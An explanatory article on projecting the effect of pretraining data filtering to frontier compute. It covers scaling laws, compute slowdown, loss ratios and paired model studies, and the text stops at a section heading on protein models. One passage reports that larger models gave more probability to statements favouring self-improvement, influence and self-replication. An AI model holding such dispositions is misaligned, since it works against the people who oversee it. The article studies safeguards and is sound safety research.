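# Projecting the gap between filtered and unfiltered language models to frontier compute

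## Paired filtered and unfiltered models, and why their gap has to be projected

Pretraining data filtering is a safety technique for large language models. The developer removes text about a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model has little chance to learn it. To measure a filter's effect, researchers train two models that differ only in whether the filter was used, and compare what each knows about the subject. This is cheap with small models, but developers can rarely afford the second model at the scale of the largest commercial systems. Researchers therefore have to project the filter's effect at that scale by measuring the difference at several small sizes and extending the trend upward.

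### Pretraining and the hazard filter

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. During pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, through the network and adjusts the parameters so that the network better predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody selects which facts the model should learn, and it tends to learn whatever helps prediction, including both the symptoms of anthrax and the rules of French grammar. The result is a base model, which the developer turns into an assistant through later stages known as post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

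Most safeguards are added after pretraining. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests or add a second system that blocks them, but the knowledge stays in the base model, where clever prompting or a little further training can bring it out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore argue that it is better to intervene in the training data, since a capability is extremely hard to remove once it is in a base model.

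The filter is usually a classifier, a much smaller model that scores how likely each piece of the corpus is to belong to the unwanted subject. The developer picks a cutoff and filters everything that scores above it. A document-level filter discards whole documents, while a token-level filter acts on individual tokens within them. Rathi and Radford tried two versions of token-level filtering. In one, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. The other also replaces them with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees them.

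Both kinds of filter make two types of error. A strict cutoff removes harmless text along with hazardous text, while a lenient one lets hazardous text through. In the second case, called leakage, the model trains on forget-domain text that the filter missed. Even small amounts of leakage may matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from stray phrases in English documents, although its developers had aimed for an English-only corpus. Bengio and colleagues add practical difficulties, including that the web contains many languages and that the same passage can be harmful in one context and useful in another.

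The forget domain is the knowledge that the filter is meant to keep out, such as virology. The retain domain is the knowledge it should leave intact. The most informative part of the retain domain is neighbouring material, such as general biology, because a crude filter can keep a model from learning about viruses by keeping it from learning about cells. Much of the research uses a harmless stand-in for the forget domain. Rathi and Radford chose medicine, with biology as the neighbour to protect, because they lacked the resources for models large enough to give a signal on actual dangerous capabilities.

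### Loss, compute and the scaling law

Small models answer few expert questions correctly whether or not anyone filtered their data, so researchers need a measure that registers knowledge before it shows up as right answers. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss. Take a text that the model has not trained on. At each position the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and its surprise at that token is −ln *p*. The loss is the average surprise over all *T* tokens:

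L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and at one in ten the loss is 2.30. If a filtered model's loss on medical text is 0.1 nats higher than its unfiltered twin's, it gives the correct token about 10% less probability on (geometric) average. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, and notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining loss does not account for post-training.

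The other axis is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again.

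With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model or train on more text. A run is compute-optimal when the balance between the two gives the lowest loss. The common rule of thumb, from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), is about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, training compute is C ≈ 120 × N², where N is the number of parameters, so a model twice the size needs four times the compute.

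Across runs of this kind, loss falls with compute along a smooth curve that researchers describe with a scaling law, a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the floor, the loss that the family of models approaches but never goes below, however much compute it gets. Some of this loss comes from the text itself, since nobody can predict every next word. A sets the height of the curve above the floor, and the exponent α determines how fast that height shrinks as compute grows. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor; with 0.1, it removes about 21%. The regularity of these curves makes projection possible, but a curve fitted to small models may not hold for large ones.

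### The paired design

A single pair of models gives the effect of a filter at one size. To see how the effect changes with size, researchers train paired families, which are two series of models of increasing size, one trained on filtered data and the other on the original data. Each size is called a rung, and the gap is the difference between the two models on the same rung on some measure of the forget domain, such as loss on medical text, in nats.

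The comparison is meaningful only if the filter is the sole difference between the models. Architecture is easy to match, but token count takes more care because a filter removes text. If the filtered model trains only on what is left, its training run is shorter, and part of its higher loss comes from having trained on less text of every kind. The developer can make up the difference with fresh text from the same source. With token-level filtering, researchers must also decide whether to count tokens that the model processes but does not learn from before they can claim that the token counts are equal.

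Tuning can also bias the result. The best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) changes with model size. Choosing a rate for the unfiltered models and reusing it for the filtered ones could make the filter look stronger than it is. Rathi and Radford scaled the learning rate with μP, a method for transferring settings between model sizes.

The evaluation text must also be identical for both families and free of material from the wrong domain. Rathi and Radford built three sets: PubMed articles for medicine, bioRxiv articles for biology, and papers from arXiv and PhilPapers for everything else. They used a language model to remove non-medical documents from the medical set and medical ones from the others, then removed unrelated tokens in a further pass. The two non-medical sets are controls. If loss rises on all three sets, the filter has damaged the model generally,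 and the medical gap is a poor measure of the filter's effect on medicine specifically.

Developers have good reason not to train such pairs at frontier scale. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, and an unfiltered twin would require a second pretraining run just for a measurement. The twin would also contain the knowledge the filter was meant to exclude, so its owner would have to guard it against theft. An earlier, unfiltered model from the same company is a poor substitute because its architecture and the rest of its data will usually differ too. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026, which Kaplan discusses, do not help either, because they show one series per company, plotted by date, with no filtered and unfiltered versions to compare.

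Outsiders know even less. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safeguards for models whose parameters anyone can download, points out that documentation for released models often omits how much data the developer filtered.

### The distance to frontier compute

Rathi and Radford trained compute-optimal models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The two rules above give approximate figures for three of these model sizes and for hypothetical compute-optimal runs at frontier compute.

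| Parameters | Tokens (20 per parameter) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 61 million | 1.2 billion | 4 × 10^17 |
| 521 million | 10 billion | 3 × 10^19 |
| 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 4 × 10^20 |
| 910 billion | 18 trillion | 10^26 |
| 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 10^27 |

The projection extends from the largest rung to 10^26 FLOP, a factor of about 260,000, or 5.4 powers of ten. The rungs themselves cover just under three powers of ten by this arithmetic, though Rathi and Radford describe the span as two orders of magnitude. Even using the larger figure, the projection covers nearly twice as many powers of ten as the rungs do.

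The largest training runs now exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's public database of training runs lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), a New York Times article in Italian translation, puts the training of OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations, which would add a further power of ten to the distance.

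Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish relayed in a Chinese news report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). That total includes post-training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so pretraining alone took even less. The distance to project is somewhat shorter for such models, but a run of 10^25 FLOP would still use more than 10,000 times the compute of the largest rung. The worked examples here take frontier compute as 10^26 FLOP or more.

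Larger paired studies would shorten the projection, but Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, 5.4 powers of ten is almost eight years of growth.

### What a developer would learn from the answer

As compute rises, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models can widen, stay the same or close, and which of these happens may depend on the unit used to measure it. The most convenient unit for a developer is the compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute at which the unfiltered family reaches the same forget-domain loss.

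If the slowdown grows with scale, a test on small models understates the filter's effect, and the developer can treat the small-scale result as a lower bound. This is only partly reassuring, because the gap compares two models and doesn't directly measure how much hazardous knowledge the filtered one contains. Suppose the slowdown reaches 1,000 at 10^26 FLOP. On the forget domain, the filtered model then matches an unfiltered model trained with 10^23 FLOP, about 250 times the compute of Rathi and Radford's largest model. It could contain far more hazardous knowledge than any model in the experiment used to test the filter. For its forget-domain loss to stop falling, the slowdown would have to grow in proportion to compute, increasing tenfold for every tenfold increase in compute.

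If the slowdown is constant, filtering delays the model's acquisition of the knowledge. When frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold slowdown means that a filtered frontier model would match, on the forget domain, an unfiltered frontier model from a little under three years earlier. That delay may be useful to a developer who wants time for other defences to mature, but it is little use to one who has promised that the model will never have the knowledge.

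If the gap closes as compute grows, a small-scale test will make the filter look more effective than it will be at frontier scale. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover that a filter is ineffective only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain from scratch. Without an unfiltered twin for comparison, the developer has to test the finished model directly for hazardous knowledge. The projection matters most for open-weight models, because users can switch off systems that screen requests and answers, and nobody can recall the released copies. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still fall back on such systems if the filter fails.

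Expert surveys have not settled which case applies. Casper and colleagues write that it is "unclear whether larger and more sample-efficient models require increasingly extensive filtering", where a sample-efficient model is one that learns more from each example. They worry about leakage, because an amount of missed text that is harmless to a small model might be enough to teach a large one. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues note "challenges with curation errors and scaling" and say that the relationship between training data and the capabilities that result from it is not yet fully understood. Their discussion of scale mostly concerns the labour of filtering huge datasets, and it leaves open whether a filter works better or worse on a larger model. The two documents are not independent, since Casper belongs to the report's writing group and Bengio co-authored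 Casper's survey. Rathi and Radford found that the gap widened with scale, but they tested only up to about 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

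## Four ways to measure the gap, and why they can disagree

Rathi and Radford report that the gap widens with scale, by which they mean that the compute slowdown grows. The same loss curves also give the difference between the two losses in nats and the ratio between them, while exam scores give a difference in accuracy. These four measures can move in different directions as compute grows, so a claim that the gap widens is clear only if the measure is specified.

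An invented pair of families shows how this happens. Let c be training compute divided by 10^18 FLOP, and suppose that forget-domain loss in nats follows two power laws:

unfiltered loss = 3.5 × c^(−0.06)

filtered loss = 3.8 × c^(−0.03)

These models are hypothetical, and their loss curves have no irreducible term, which keeps the algebra short. At 10^18 FLOP the losses are 3.50 and 3.80 nats. At 4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly the compute used for Rathi and Radford's largest model, they are 2.44 and 3.17 nats.

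### Loss difference, loss ratio and accuracy difference

The loss difference is the filtered model's loss minus the unfiltered model's. In the invented pair, it grows from 0.30 nats at 10^18 FLOP to 0.73 nats at 4 × 10^20 FLOP. The filtered model's geometric mean probability for the correct token is therefore 26% lower than the unfiltered model's at the smaller compute budget and 52% lower at the larger one.

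This average can hide a lot of variation between tokens. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) compares filtering with a method that trains each sensitive subject into a separate module that the developer can later switch off. In the paper's sample sentences, models with a subject removed did worse mainly on its specialist words, such as "fission" and "latency", and hardly at all on function words. A modest average gap may therefore reflect a large gap on a few specialist words, and the average shrinks as ordinary prose makes up more of the evaluation text.

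Nats per token are also hard to compare between studies, because a token covers a different amount of text in each. Rathi and Radford used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and Roland and colleagues used one of about 50,000. A token from a larger vocabulary usually covers more text. Bits per byte avoid this problem by dividing the total surprise by the length of the text in bytes.

A high loss can also exaggerate a model's ignorance. A filtered model may give medical words a tiny probability only because nothing in training rewarded it for producing them. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss is a "privileged" measure for the version of their filter that stops the model from learning to predict flagged tokens, and they add exam questions partly for that reason. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from small models trained on Wikipedia. They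 instead fit a correction to each finished model's output scores before measuring its loss.

The loss ratio is the filtered model's loss divided by the unfiltered model's. It rises from 1.09 to 1.30 in the invented pair. The ratio is the same in nats and in bits, and the tokenizer matters much less because both models share it. However, the ratio depends on how much of the loss no model could remove. If one nat of each loss at 10^18 FLOP were noise in the text, the remaining losses would be 2.80 and 2.50, and their ratio would be 1.12 instead of 1.09. The difference would still be 0.30 nats.

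The accuracy difference is the unfiltered model's score on a benchmark minus the filtered model's, in percentage points. It is the easiest measure to explain to a policymaker but the hardest to project. Guessing yields 25% on four-option questions, so two small models can both score 25% even when their losses are far apart. If the filtered model stays at chance, any growth in the difference comes from the unfiltered model's progress. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so once the unfiltered model gets nearly everything right, the difference has little room to grow and shrinks as the filtered model improves.

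Rathi and Radford's filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance, the lower limit, on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, while the unfiltered model did substantially better. Their smaller unfiltered models were too weak to show whether filtering made any difference, so the results give an accuracy gap at one size and no trend to extend. Putting the invented pair on this scale would require another curve, from loss to accuracy.

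### Compute slowdown from a family of finished models

The same fall in loss takes more compute when the loss is already low. For example, Shilov and colleagues write that going from a loss of 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than going from 3 to 2. In the invented unfiltered family, a reduction of 0.1 nats takes 1.6 times the compute when the loss starts at 3.5 and 3.2 times when it starts at 1.5. The compute slowdown accounts for this because it compares compute instead of loss.

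Rathi and Radford calculate it in four steps:

1. Train the unfiltered family, one finished model per rung, and plot final medical loss against compute with both axes logarithmic.
2. Join neighbouring points with straight lines.
3. Take a filtered model trained with compute C_f, and find the compute C_b at which the unfiltered line reaches the same loss.
4. Compare C_f with C_b.

For example, the invented filtered model at 4 × 10^20 FLOP has a loss of 3.17. Suppose the unfiltered family has models at 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, with losses of 3.50 and 3.05. On logarithmic axes, 3.17 lies 71% of the way from the first loss to the second, which puts C_b at about 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP. The filtered model used about 79 times as much compute to reach the same loss, so its slowdown is 79.

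Rathi and Radford's appendix defines the "relative compute slowdown" as C_b/C_f, which would make this example 1/79, or 0.013. Their headline figure, a slowdown of more than 7,000 for their largest models, uses the inverse ratio, C_f/C_b. Anyone who reuses the printed formula has to invert it to get a comparable number.

Large slowdowns also depend on the low-compute end of the unfiltered curve. By the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, a slowdown of 7,000 at 4 × 10^20 FLOP puts the matching unfiltered run at about 6 × 10^16 FLOP, well below the 4 × 10^17 of Rathi and Radford's smallest reported rung. Their list of architectures also includes a 13-million-parameter model, which would need about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. If that model served as a baseline rung, the figure of 7,000 is interpolated between two very small models. If not, it is extrapolated below the smallest baseline rung.

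Shilov and colleagues use a similar method. They trained four unfiltered models, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, and fitted a single power law through their final losses instead of joining the points. They report a "compute penalty", the percentage of the baseline's compute that an unfiltered model could have saved while reaching the filtered model's loss. Their two filters had penalties of 95% and 96% on biology, which correspond to slowdowns of 20 and 25. Large slowdowns look similar as percentages, since a slowdown of 100 is a penalty of 99% and one of 7,000 is a penalty of 99.986%.

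The penalties on general knowledge were negative, at −10% and −15%. Shilov and colleagues kept total compute fixed, so the filtered models trained on more text about other subjects in place of the biology text and ended up slightly ahead of the baseline. A slowdown below 1 on the retain domain can therefore result from how the researchers matched the two runs.

### Compute ratio from one learning curve

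Roland and colleagues need fewer finished models to do their conversion. At each model size they follow the unfiltered baseline during training and measure its loss on each subject about 100 times, at equal intervals. This gives a learning curve, to which they fit

L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps so far and s₀ shifts the start of the curve. Since every step of a given model costs the same, steps stand in for compute. They then take the final loss of a filtered model of the same size, find the step at which the fitted curve reaches that loss, and divide by the corresponding step for the baseline's own final loss. The result is the compute ratio. A ratio of 0.65 means that the filtered model ended training about as good at the subject as the baseline was 65% of the way through.

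Inverting a ratio of 0.65 gives a slowdown of about 1.5, but Rathi and Radford's method would give a different number for the same models, mainly because a learning curve holds model size fixed. A large model stopped early has seen too little text for its size, so a smaller compute-optimal model can reach the same loss with less compute. The learning curve therefore puts the matching point at a higher compute than a family of finished models would, which makes the implied slowdown smaller.

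The difference is largest when the filter works well. At a slowdown of 10,000, the matching unfiltered model in a compute-optimal family has a hundredth of the parameters and trains on a hundredth of the text. On the learning curve of Roland and colleagues' largest model, which has 5 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, the same fraction of compute covers only the first 10 million tokens, when the model has barely started to learn. The curve has about 100 equally spaced measurements, with almost no data below 1% of the run, so any ratio under 0.01 would depend on the fitted formula alone.

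The learning rate schedule can also bias the comparison. Roland and colleagues lower the learning rate over the last 10% of each run, which usually reduces the loss quickly. The filtered model's final loss includes this late improvement, but most points on the baseline's learning curve do not. Dividing by the baseline's final loss, read off the same curve, largely cancels the bias if the late improvement lowers both losses by the same proportion. The proportions may differ for a subject that only one of the models was trained on.

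Averaging can also make the measures disagree. Roland and colleagues average compute ratios over the subjects that a model was meant not to learn. If one subject has a ratio of 0.1 and another 0.9, the average ratio is 0.5, which looks like a twofold slowdown. But the slowdowns for the two subjects are 10 and 1.1, which average 5.6.

The compute ratio is still useful for comparing methods at one model size, which takes little compute and is what Roland and colleagues mostly use it for. It also shows whether a filter's effect grows with model size, provided that every size gets the same treatment. But it would be a mistake to fit one line through both Roland and colleagues' ratios and Rathi and Radford's slowdowns.

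### Relative scaling laws

The loss ratio has its own scaling law. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, wanted to know whether scale helps all kinds of text equally, which an ordinary scaling law hides by averaging over a mixed test set. They compare a model's error on one kind of text, the treatment, with its error on another, the baseline. If both errors follow power laws in compute C, so does their ratio:

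G(C) = treatment error / baseline error = γ × C^(Δβ)

Here γ measures the initial disparity, and Δβ is the baseline's exponent minus the treatment's. The gap widens if Δβ is positive, narrows if it is negative, and stays constant if it is zero. Held and colleagues interpret the sign only when it is significant at the 5% level in a bootstrap test, which repeats the fit on resampled data. They prefer a ratio to a difference because a small absolute gap in loss can greatly affect how useful a big model is.

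They trained 255 models with budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, 85 on each of three corpora: openly licensed text, filtered web pages, and web pages mixed with synthetic rewrites. At each budget they tried several splits between parameters and tokens and used the compute-optimal ones for the fits.

The gaps behaved differently in each of three case studies. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, they narrowed with scale. With the openly licensed corpus, the humanities began 29% behind science and technical subjects, but by 10^20 FLOP every subject group was within 5% of science and technical subjects. In the study of written English, Canadian English gained on American English with scale, Singaporean English stayed about level relative to it, and Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind. In the third study, on statements about risky AI behaviour, larger models gave more probability to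 answers in favour of self-improvement, influence and self-replication, but not to those in favour of scheming or resisting correction. These last results measure which statements a model endorses and are weak evidence of what it would do.

A filter study reverses the set-up by using two training sets and one test text, but the algebra is the same. Held and colleagues do something similar in an appendix, using the ratio to compare training algorithms on the same text. They find that one algorithm's early lead shrinks with scale.

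Their English results suggest that filtering should lower the exponent. Across ten varieties of English, performance improved faster with scale on those with more English speakers online when the test corpus was compiled, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84. If scarce training text slows improvement, removing nearly all the relevant text should slow it more. The MMLU results suggest the opposite, since performance on law and philosophy caught up even with training on web corpora that contain little good material on them. But those corpora may still contain far more of that material than a filter would leave, and two orders of magnitude in compute is a short range for inferring a general trend.

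Held and colleagues also varied model size and token count separately. The English varieties shifted relative to one another as the models grew, but stayed almost parallel when a model of fixed size trained on more tokens. A single run's learning curve varies only the token count, so if forget-domain gaps behave the same way, the curve will miss much of what changes across a model family. This is another reason not to treat a compute ratio as a slowdown.

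### The slowdown formula and its slope

For two families that follow power laws, the slowdown has a simple formula. Let the unfiltered loss be A × C^(−a) and the filtered loss B × C^(−b). A filtered model trained with compute C matches an unfiltered one trained with compute C′ when

A × C′^(−a) = B × C^(−b)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a)

The slowdown S is C/C′, so

S = (B/A)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a)

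On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope 1 − b/a. The slope shows how the filtered family is doing:

- **Slope 0:** the exponents are equal. The filtered family stays a constant factor of compute behind.
- **Slope between 0 and 1:** the filtered family still improves on the forget domain, but more slowly than the unfiltered one.
- **Slope 1:** the filtered family has stopped improving (b = 0), and all extra compute is wasted as far as the forget domain is concerned.

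A negative slope means that the filtered family is catching up, and a slope above 1 means that its forget-domain loss rises with scale. In the invented pair, the slope is 1 − 0.03/0.06 = 0.5, so a hundredfold increase in compute raises the slowdown tenfold. That increase still improves the filtered model as much as a tenfold increase would improve an unfiltered model starting from the same loss.

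Rathi and Radford observe that their filtered families have smaller exponents on medicine than the unfiltered one, which is the condition for a positive slope. A positive slope alone does not show that the filtered models have nearly stopped improving, because any filtered exponent b between 0 and the unfiltered exponent a gives a slope between 0 and 1. The slope is constant only if both curves are pure power laws. Floors make it change with compute, so a projection has to allow for them.

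The formula also connects slowdown to the loss ratio. If G is the filtered loss divided by the unfiltered loss, then

S = G^(1/a)

Slowdown and loss ratio therefore always move in the same direction, and Held and colleagues' sign test gives the same result as the slope test. But the slowdown changes much more than the loss ratio. With a = 0.06, the power 1/a is about 17, so a 1% rise in the loss ratio raises the slowdown by 18%. This is why slowdowns reach the thousands while the corresponding losses look fairly similar on a graph, and why a small error in a measured loss causes a much larger one in the slowdown.

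### How one pair of curves can widen and close

The table extends the invented pair to frontier compute and beyond. The last column gives the compute of the unfiltered model with the same forget-domain loss as the filtered one.

| Compute (FLOP) | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Difference (nats) | Ratio | Slowdown | Matching unfiltered compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 0.30 | 1.09 | 4 | 2.5 × 10^17 |
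| 4 × 10^20 | 2.44 | 3.17 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 79 | 5.1 × 10^18 |
| 10^26 | 1.16 | 2.19 | 1.03 | 1.89 | 39,000 | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| 7 × 10^26 | 1.03 | 2.06 | 1.03 | 2.00 | 100,000 | 6.7 × 10^21 |
| 10^30 | 0.67 | 1.66 | 0.99 | 2.49 | 3.9 million | 2.5 × 10^23 |

The slowdown and the loss ratio grow without limit, but the difference in nats peaks near 7 × 10^26 FLOP and then shrinks. Between 10^25 and 10^30 FLOP, the slowdown rises from about 12,000 to 3.9 million, while the difference goes from 1.01 to 0.99 nats. Someone who measured only the difference over that range might conclude that the filter's effect had levelled off.

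The difference in nats shrinks because the unfiltered family has less loss left to remove. For a given percentage increase in compute, each family's loss falls by an amount proportional to its exponent times its current loss. At first the unfiltered loss falls faster because its exponent is twice as large. The two fall equally fast when the filtered loss reaches twice the unfiltered loss, and after that the filtered loss falls faster. In general, the difference peaks when the ratio of filtered to unfiltered loss reaches a/b.

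If the difference in nats grows with compute, the slowdown must grow too, as long as each tenfold increase in compute lowers the unfiltered loss by less than the one before. But if the difference in nats shrinks, the slowdown can grow, stay constant or fall. Suppose the invented filtered family had the same exponent as the unfiltered one, 0.06. Its slowdown would stay at about 4 at every scale, while the difference would fall from 0.30 nats at 10^18 FLOP to 0.10 at 10^26. A shrinking gap in nats is therefore weak evidence that a filter is failing until someone converts the gap into compute.

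A filtered model can still improve on the forget domain as its slowdown grows. At 10^26 FLOP, the hypothetical filtered model has a slowdown of 39,000, but its forget-domain loss is 2.19 nats, lower than the unfiltered model's 2.44 at 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

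## What paired model families have shown so far

Four studies published in 2026 trained paired model families at several sizes. In three of them, the gap on the forget domain grew with model size. In the fourth, it grew for token-level filtering but stayed roughly flat, in nats, for document-level filtering. The studies removed different material and measured the gap in different units, so their trends are easier to compare than the sizes of their gaps.

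### The models and the filters

Rathi and Radford trained four model families on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. One was unfiltered, one used document-level filtering, and the other two each used one of the two versions of token-level filtering. They chose FineWeb-Edu because even 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on more ordinary web text did poorly on medical benchmarks, so filtering would have had little medical capability to remove.

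Medical text is spread thinly through this corpus. The document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical. Only around 23% of all documents had no medical tokens. Document filtering therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical phrases in the documents it keeps.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, nearly repeated this experiment. They used the same corpus, forget domain and ratio of tokens to parameters, and nearly the same architecture, at four sizes from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They mainly study a method that trains a model to get worse at medicine during pretraining, but they also trained ordinary filtered models for comparison. Their document filter removes the documents with the most medical content until 20% of the corpus's tokens are gone. On a test set, this cutoff caught 99% of the medical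 documents, but more than half of the documents it removed were not medical. Their token filter replaces 15% of all tokens with a placeholder at the three smaller sizes and 20% at the largest.

The two studies also differ in their optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter adjustments. Glarou and Jaggi used a recent one, Muon, which Rathi and Radford had tried and dropped because it left their larger models undertrained. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each of their models only once.

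Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the widest range of any of the language-model studies. Their corpus is 99% general text and code. The other 1% is split equally between virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers and programs in Lisp, a rare programming language that stands in for specialised or proprietary code. In the scaling experiment, they trained the filtered models on the general text and the virology papers, so the forget domain was cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. They also trained their modular models at each size.

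Roland and colleagues filtered the data by leaving out whole datasets instead of using a classifier, which rules out labelling errors within those datasets. But the general text still includes educational web pages, some of which presumably discuss computer security and nuclear physics.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the architecture of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids, much as a text model predicts missing words. Biologists use such models to predict the effects of mutations, and developers usually release the models' parameters openly.

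Their forget domain was viral proteins, and they tried four nested filters:

- The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the corpus.
- The next removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), 0.26%.
- The third removed all viral proteins, 0.88%.
- The broadest also removed non-viral proteins with similar sequences, 4.8%.

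At 3 billion parameters they trained only the two broadest filters and the unfiltered model. There is one run per model.

Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so the smallest saw about 39,000 tokens per parameter and the largest about 105. This isolates the effect of model size, but the models do not lie on a compute-optimal curve, unlike those in the other three studies.

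### How solid the largest slowdowns are

At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford measured a slowdown of about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for the token filter that hides flagged tokens completely. The first figure is much more secure because the matching unfiltered run used about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which is between the compute used for the 224-million and 521-million-parameter models. For the second figure, as calculated earlier, the matching run would use less compute than the smallest reported model.

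The largest model in the series used about 890 times as much compute as the smallest, so any slowdown above 890 falls outside the range the series covers. Rathi and Radford's 13-million-parameter architecture would extend the range far enough, but they mention using it only as the basis of a deliberately weak classifier. For that purpose they trained it on four times the compute-optimal amount of text, so it would not fit in the series anyway.

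A more cautious reading is that the slowdown was at least 890-fold, because the token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model with 61 million. Whether the true figure is 2,000 or 7,000 depends on the shape of the unfiltered curve below 61 million parameters.

The document-filtering result also limits how quickly the slowdown can have grown. A filter with no effect has a slowdown of 1, so the steepest plausible rise is from 1 at the smallest scale to 30 at the largest. Over an 890-fold range of compute, that gives an average slope of 0.5 on logarithmic axes. By the slope formula for pure power laws, the document-filtered family's exponent on medical text was then at least half the unfiltered family's, which means it still improved substantially on medical text as compute grew, though more slowly than the unfiltered family.

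In a separate experiment with models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford also varied when token filtering began. Waiting until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Training one unfiltered model halfway and then splitting the run into filtered and unfiltered branches would therefore save compute but underestimate the gap, because the filtered branch would already have learned much of the forget domain.

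### Why the other language-model gaps look smaller

Glarou and Jaggi's document filter raised loss on PubMed articles by 0.23 nats at 521 million parameters and by 0.21 nats at 1.03 billion. The smaller gap at the larger size doesn't necessarily contradict Rathi and Radford, because the unfiltered model's loss also fell. If it fell with an exponent of 0.06, as in the invented pair of the previous section, it dropped by about 8%, while the gap dropped by about 9%. The ratio of the two models' losses and the slowdown would then have hardly changed. Even this comparison is uncertain, because with rounding the gap could have dropped by anything from 4% to 13%. One run at each of two sizes is not enough to distinguish a slowdown that grows gradually from one that stays constant.

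Roland and colleagues found that the compute ratio on the forget domains fell as the models grew, so the gap widened. They plot the ratios for the filtered models but don't list them. A side experiment at 200 million parameters gives an idea of the scale. In it, two modular methods that closely track data filtering had forget ratios between 0.61 and 0.70, equivalent to slowdowns of only 1.4 to 1.6 times.

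The contrast with Rathi and Radford's figures arises partly because a ratio taken from one model's learning curve gives a smaller slowdown than a comparison across finished models. The other likely reason is the amount of forget-domain text in the unfiltered corpus, since a model trained on little text about a subject has only a small lead over a filtered model. Each of Roland and colleagues' sensitive domains made up 0.25% of the training data. In FineWeb-Edu, Glarou and Jaggi's token classifier labels 9.2% of tokens as medical, about 37 times that share, at the cutoff that best balances its two kinds of error.

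The size of a gap therefore depends on the unfiltered corpus as well as the filter. Probably very little of a web corpus is truly hazardous text, so Roland and colleagues' setting may be more realistic than the medical one in this respect, and a slowdown in the thousands may be too much to expect.

The pairing of Roland and colleagues' models also has a flaw. A large training batch does not fit in memory, so the software processes it in pieces and adds up their contributions before adjusting the parameters. For the unfiltered models, the pieces of a batch came from a mixture of domains, but for the filtered models below 5 billion parameters, they all came from the same domain. In the experiment at 200 million parameters, an unfiltered model trained on single-domain batches reached a compute ratio of 0.95 on general text and 0.76 on virology, compared with 1.00 for its twin trained on mixed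 batches.

The handicap grows with the number of pieces per batch, which is highest for the largest models, so it could explain some of the apparent widening of the gap up to 2 billion parameters. At 5 billion, both families used mixed batches, so the comparison is fair. However, there is only one run of each model at 2 billion and at 5 billion, compared with three at each smaller size.

### The gap in protein models

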